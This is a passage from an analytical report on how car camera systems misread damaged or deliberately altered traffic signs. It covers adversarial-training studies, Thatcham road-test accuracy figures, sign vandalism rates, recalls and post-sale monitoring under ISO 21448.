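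These results come from one small network and very small pictures, and there is contrary evidence. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) applied adversarial training to software that plans a car's path directly from camera images. The trained software also did better under six natural disturbances, including snow and frost, and its average error fell by 0.15. The software wasn't reading signs, but the result shows that training against deliberate changes can also protect some systems against natural ones. The training method seems to matter as much as the training data.

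*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) offers the most promising evidence that one remedy could address both accidental and deliberate errors. It tests an attack that imitates natural damage. The researchers printed 50 altered signs, photographed them indoors and outdoors, and found that the marks severely impaired recognition. Training on such signs made the software more robust to them and more accurate on clean signs. It would be useful to know whether the software also became more accurate on signs with real wear, since the marks in the study were deliberate. Morgulis and colleagues similarly thought that their grey patterns could pass for wear or sun damage. An inspector who finds such a sign may not be able to tell whether the damage was accidental or deliberate.

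There is less evidence on whether software that copes with accidental damage also copes with an attack. McAfee's laboratory classifier read a speed sign correctly when the researchers blocked part of it or put stickers in random places, but failed when they chose the places carefully. McAfee gives no counts, and this was one classifier, but the result is easy to explain. Suppose that only one in 1,000 possible positions for a strip of tape makes a camera misread a sign. Randomly placed strips will cause an error about once in 1,000 signs, so a test with 300 of them will probably find none. An attacker who knows the position will succeed nearly every time. A random test measures how common such positions are, so it can miss a weakness that an attacker needs only one position to exploit.

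Redesigning signs might reduce both accidental and deliberate errors. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) changes the design of signs so that software can tell them apart more reliably when somebody has stuck a patch on them. In an online study with 118 participants, people who saw the redesigned signs identified 90 per cent in one version and 93 per cent in another, and the researchers judged the better version roughly as easy to recognise as existing signs. Mobileye's spokesperson said that regulators determine the fonts on signs. A font in which a 3 looks less like an 8 would presumably make bark, paint and tape less dangerous, and it would help human drivers too. But it would take a long time to reach every road, and car makers can't require it.

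### An experiment on one test plan or two

For now, a manufacturer should treat accidental and deliberate sign errors as one weakness that needs two sets of tests. Engineers can analyse what the car does with a wrong reading in the same way for both, as in the school example. But good results with dirty signs or rain are not yet evidence that the car can read taped signs, or vice versa.

One experiment could overturn this. Researchers would train four copies of the same sign reader, each on the same number of images. One copy would see only clean signs, another signs with natural damage, a third deliberately altered signs, and the last a mixture of damaged and altered ones. All four would then face three groups of signs that were not in their training:

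- worn and dirty signs that road crews have taken down
- signs with strips of tape in random places
- signs with strips of the same size in the worst place that an expert can find

The expert would have to search for new strip positions for each copy, because a position that fools one may not fool another. Testing all four copies with the same strips would make the trained ones look safer than they are. The copies would also have to run in a moving car with a normal sign memory, since success on single frames has not reliably predicted what happens as a car approaches a sign. Drivers could read the same signs from the same distances, which would finally test Mobileye's claim.

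The researchers should decide beforehand how to interpret the result. Suppose the copy trained on clean signs misreads 10 per cent of the worn signs and 60 per cent of those with chosen strips. If training on natural damage cuts these rates to 1 and 6 per cent, it reduces both tenfold, and one set of tests could largely serve both the safety and security teams. If it cuts them to 1 and 50 per cent, the security team needs its own tests. As with the faded signs earlier, each group would need about 300 different signs without a misreading to support a rate below 1 per cent. The result would apply only to that sign reader and training method, so a manufacturer would have to repeat at least the expert's search after every major software change.

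## How often signs are misread, defaced or attacked on real roads

Tests with prepared signs can show what a car misreads. To estimate the risk, a manufacturer also needs to know how often its cars meet such signs in traffic and how often they misread ordinary ones. Road tests give a rough error rate, and road authorities keep partial records of damaged signs. Nobody seems to have counted signs altered to mislead cars.

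### Speed-limit accuracy in production cars

The most recent road measurement comes from Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, its team drove three cars a total of just over 4,500 miles on a wide variety of roads over more than three weeks. The team scored each car by the share of the distance over which it displayed the correct limit, the measure used for EU approval, and by how often it displayed the correct limit when the limit changed.

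| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change | Wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | About 1 in 4 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | About 1 in 6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | About 1 in 10 |

All three cars would pass the EU's 90 per cent threshold. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that the testers ignored delays of up to two seconds, so slow displays don't explain the lower scores. Thatcham considers the three systems representative of 10 per cent of those in new cars.

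The two scores together indicate how long the errors lasted. The MG was wrong at 25.7 per cent of the changes but over only 8.7 per cent of the distance. If every error began at a change, the average stretch with a wrong limit was about a third as long as the average stretch between changes. For the BMW, it was about a sixth. The cars may have corrected themselves at the next repeater sign, or most errors may have occurred where the limit changes often, as in towns and at roadworks. The second explanation would be more worrying because more people are on foot in those places.

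Neither report gives the number of speed limit changes each car passed. Even with only 100 changes per car, the gap between the MG and the BMW would be about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gap between the MG and the Tesla could be due to chance if each car passed that few changes.

The displayed limit can come from a camera, a map or both, so the scores are not error rates for reading signs. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED signs. The first is a map problem and the second is probably a camera problem, but there are no published counts of either, or of misread dirty or defaced signs. Al-Ani also said that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually by 10 mph, while the BMW was much further off. The BMW made the fewest errors, but it may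 therefore have made some of the more dangerous ones.

All three cars displayed limits that do not exist in the UK (5, 10, 15 and 100 mph). *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports Thatcham's warning that such a reading can make a car brake or accelerate harshly if its adaptive cruise control follows the displayed limit. Al-Ani wants manufacturers to filter out limits that a country doesn't use. Under ISO 21448, the missing filter is an insufficiency of specification, even if a performance insufficiency in the camera software caused the 100 mph reading. The filter would also stop a British car from accepting 80 mph, but it would not catch a 30 misread as a 60.

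Older results are similar, though not directly comparable. The German accident research institute VUFO (2018) describes a test by the motoring club ADAC in which five cars with cameras and satellite navigation had an error rate of about 10 per cent in real traffic. VUFO's review of earlier studies found accuracy of 75 to 97 per cent on real roads. Few studies covered rain or night driving, so VUFO assumed an error rate of 15 to 25 per cent for those conditions.

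Better data may come from Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings. According to Autocar, Euro NCAP's road drive used to cover 60 miles and now covers about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries. That should be enough to measure an error rate of one in ten, but far too little to support a claim of one in 10,000, the illustrative limit given earlier for missed stop signs. Euro NCAP says in its protocol for lorries that the speed-limit test is not meant to provide statistically significant evidence.

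### Defaced, missing and hidden signs

According to VUFO, car makers ranked vandalism and graffiti among the greatest obstacles to sign recognition, along with poor sign position and foliage. VUFO also cites a claim by the European Union Road Federation that a third of Germany's 25 million signs are unreadable. The federation represents the road industry, which would benefit from replacing the signs, and VUFO doesn't say how the federation defined "unreadable".

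Field studies in the United States give very different figures because they measure different things. A study for the North Carolina Department of Transportation found that about 2.37 per cent of inspected signs were damaged each year. Iowa State University's *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019) says that vandals are "believed" to damage one sign in ten each year, an estimate rather than a count. *Analysis of sign damage and failure* (Boggs, Heaslip and Louisell, 2013) used a survey of 1,716 signs in Utah. It found that 93 per cent reflected enough light, but 28 per cent were so damaged that their legibility was in question.

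The Utah figure is the share of damaged signs at one moment, while the other two are yearly rates. How often a car meets damaged signs depends on the share at one moment, which is roughly the yearly rate multiplied by the average time a damaged sign stays up. Cowboy State Daily's *People Steal Wyoming’s Road Signs Because They Think They’re “Cool”* (2024) reports that the state's transport department inspects a third of the signs in five counties each year. If nobody reports a damaged sign there, an inspector finds it after a year and a half on average. At North Carolina's damage rate, about 3.6 per cent of signs would then be damaged but undiscovered at any time.

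Only some of this damage is deliberate. An undated Associated Press report from Wyoming says that more than 500 signs were due for replacement, and that people had shot almost 100 of them and deliberately damaged about 50 in other ways, roughly 30 per cent in total. The department replaces a shot sign only if it has at least two bullet holes, so the count leaves out signs with a single hole, even one in the middle of a digit.

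English records have similar gaps. The watchdog Transport Focus invited road users to report problem signs on the motorways and major roads run by the government company National Highways. Transport Focus' *Sort my sign progress report November 22* (2022) counts 296 reports since February 2020, with between 52 and 74 in each of five categories: confusing, damaged, missing, unreadable and other. These counts can't be turned into a rate, because most drivers who pass a bad sign don't report it. National Highways (2024) wrote that it wanted to improve its awareness of missing signs and admitted that it could do more about signs hidden by vegetation.

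*Obscuring Graffiti on Road Sins here* (2026) includes National Highways' reply to a report of graffiti on direction signs. The company aims to remove offensive graffiti within 24 hours of an inspection, but leaves other graffiti in place because removal is expensive and people do it again. A line that turns a 3 into an 8 is not offensive, although the company would presumably act faster if an inspector noticed that a speed limit had changed. Inoffensive marks on signs can stay up for a long time.

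*Out of date road signage* (2026) states that Suffolk County Council holds information on how many complaints it has received about outdated or misleading signs. The council withheld this information under section 12 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers requests that would cost too much to answer.

### Recalls and investigations

Recalls show which problems reached a regulator, but not how often a problem occurs, because a recall notice gives the number of cars and not the number of signs they passed. The notices don't use the terms of ISO 21448, so the classification below is a matter of judgement. The makers involved are Tesla and Waymo, and the regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

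| Case in the United States | What the cars did | Likely insufficiency | Was sign reading the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla recall, 2022 | Rolled slowly through some stop signs | Specification | No |
| Tesla recall, 2023 | Could enter junctions without stopping fully at a stop sign, and respond too little to new speed limits | Either | Possibly |
| NHTSA inquiry into Tesla, opened 2025 | Allegedly broke traffic laws, mainly at red lights and by entering the wrong lane | Not established | Mostly no |
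| Waymo recall over school buses | Passed buses that had stopped for children | Probably specification or planning | Probably not |

As Koopman and Widen describe, Tesla had programmed the rolling stop in the 2022 case. A car has to recognise a stop sign before it can apply such a rule, so the problem was the rule itself, and better sign reading would not have helped.

The 2023 recall is harder to classify. A car that enters a 30 zone at 50 may have missed the sign, or it may have read the sign correctly and slowed too late. Missing the sign would be a performance insufficiency of the camera software. Slowing too late could be a gap in the specification, for instance if it did not state how soon the car must reach the new speed. A driver would see the same behaviour in both cases, so only the car's internal data could show which occurred.

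The Waymo recall involves a sign, because a stopped American school bus extends an arm with a small stop sign on it. But in the incident that led to an official inquiry, the driverless car stopped and then drove around the bus. This suggests that the car detected something it had to stop for, and that its rules for moving off again were wrong.

These cases support analysing the whole response to a sign, as ISO 21448 does, but they are of almost no use for estimating an error rate for sign reading. None of them is known to involve an altered sign.

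### Monitoring after the sale (Clause 13)

The two main parts of Clause 13 of ISO 21448 cover what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve problems. According to ISO, an insufficiency can be unknown at any point in a product's life, so the work must continue after the sale. For a sign reader, a manufacturer would have to watch for at least four things: new triggering conditions, such as a type of electronic sign that the camera can't read; changes in the signs themselves; drivers who use the function in unexpected ways; and errors that occur more often than assumed in the safety case.

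Misreadings are hard to notice. According to Porsche, whose engineering subsidiary tests such functions, a developer in the passenger seat compares each sign with the car's reading during road tests and notes the errors by hand. Nobody does this in customers' cars. Drivers may notice a wrong reading, but most will ignore it or switch the function off, and neither response gives the manufacturer a clear report.

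Data from many cars can partly replace the passenger. *Traffic Signs*, a Mercedes-Benz web page, describes how the company's cars record the type, value, shape and direction of each sign, and whether it is permanent. Each car sends this record, with its position and the time, to the company, which checks and combines the readings of many cars. According to a newer version of the page, cars pass on the data with the driver's consent. The company presents this as a data product, but a safety team could use the same records for monitoring.

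Suppose cars have reported a speed limit of 30 at one place for months and suddenly start to report 80. The road authority may have raised the limit, somebody may have altered the sign, or a software update may have changed how the cars read it. An analyst could narrow down the cause by checking whether the change coincided with a software update and whether human drivers have sped up there. If people still drive at 30, the cars are probably misreading the sign.

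Agreement between cars proves little if they all run the same software, because they may all make the same mistake. If cameras misread a 30 sign as 80 only in low sun, the process that combines the cars' readings may discard the few 80s as noise, although a safety team needs them. The method also works best on busy roads, but about 80 per cent of vandalised signs are on roads with little traffic, according to Iowa State University.

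Even if the manufacturer notices the change, it may not recognise an attack. It would need a picture of the sign and somebody who could tell tape placed to fool cameras from an ordinary sticker. Road authorities see the sign itself but have little reason to ask why someone altered it. Merton Council's *Road signs vandalised* (2025) is a typical record. A resident reported stickers and paint on a road sign under "Damage to Street Furniture", and the council replied that an officer would inspect it and a contractor would repair it if it met the criteria. Once the contractor cleans the sign, the evidence is gone. The council would probably never have learned of any misreadings the sign had caused, and car makers would probably not have heard about the stickers.

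### What the absence of reported attacks shows

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone altering a sign in ordinary traffic to make cars misread it. The known cases are staged tests by researchers. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but its strength depends on how likely an attack would be to become public.

The zero-event calculation used earlier for test drives also applies here. If each attack has an independent chance d of becoming public, the probability that N attacks produce no report is about e^(−Nd), which falls to 5 per cent when N × d is 3. If half of all attacks became public, the absence of reports would rule out more than about six attacks at 95 per cent confidence. If only one in 100 did, there could have been about 300 attacks without a report. Nobody knows d, but one in 100 seems more realistic than one in two, given how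 authorities record damaged signs and how rarely anyone checks a car's readings.

Harmful attacks would be easier to detect than harmless ones. Several crashes at the same junction would bring investigators, who might photograph the sign. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence that altered signs have not caused a series of serious crashes. It is much weaker evidence against attempts that failed, or that only made a few cars display the wrong speed limit.

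### Which events can have a rate

Sign vandalism can have a rate because it results from many people acting separately, for reasons unrelated to car software. Last year's count is therefore a fair guide to next year's. The rate can change, as it did in Wisconsin, where sign vandalism fell by 57 per cent after the state ran an information campaign and tightened its laws in the mid-1970s. But software updates to cars don't increase it.

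The rate of a deliberate act can still be estimated. Road authorities can count stolen signs, just as insurers estimate how often people steal cars. Targeted attacks are different because attackers adapt to the car, which is a main argument for treating these attacks as a cybersecurity problem. There are currently no such attacks to count, so any figure would be a guess. Even if they became common enough to count, the count would go out of date whenever the software or the attackers' knowledge changed.

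Damage records don't yet give a usable rate for vandalism because they don't separate a bullet hole in the corner of a sign from one that changes a digit. A manufacturer could get closer by running its software on photographs of real signs, such as the daytime images of more than 97,000 signs in Utah that a trained operator has already examined for vandalism. Because damage is more common on quiet roads, the manufacturer would also have to weight each sign by the traffic that passes it.

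If 3.6 per cent of signs are damaged at any time, as estimated earlier, and a car misreads every one of them, damage would account for just over a third of the BMW's errors at limit changes and about a seventh of the MG's. The actual share would be smaller, because cars read many damaged signs correctly. The estimate combines American damage rates with a British road test, and damage could account for far more if as many signs were badly damaged as in Utah. Still, it suggests that most errors on ordinary roads have other causes, such as old maps, electronic signs and signs for other lanes.

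A calculation that compares the remaining risk with a limit can therefore include graffiti and stray stickers, but not attacks. Leaving attacks out without saying so would have the same effect as assigning them a rate of zero. A safety case that claims at most one severe injury in a certain number of hours should state that the figure excludes attacked signs, and the manufacturer needs a separate argument for those.

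Drivers who see a wrong limit at every tenth or every fourth change have good reason not to trust the display. They are therefore less likely to over-rely on it, which supports the argument that the driver covers the remaining risk. But Thatcham says that drivers respond by switching the function off, which also removes its benefit. It gives no figures for how many do so.

The lack of a rate favors the cybersecurity approach, because its feasibility ratings don't need one. Monitoring helps it less, however. A security team can follow published patterns, but without pictures of suspicious signs it is unlikely to learn of an attack by someone who publishes nothing. Authorities can count graffiti, but the approach hardly covers it.

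People who judge altered signs by their effect can use the same analysis of what the car does after it misreads a sign, but they can't use one frequency for both vandalism and attacks. For vandalism, they can multiply the share of signs that are altered by the chance that the car misreads an altered sign. For an attack, they can assume that somebody has already altered the sign and then show that the car responds safely. The speed rule from the school example could pass that test if the map is right.
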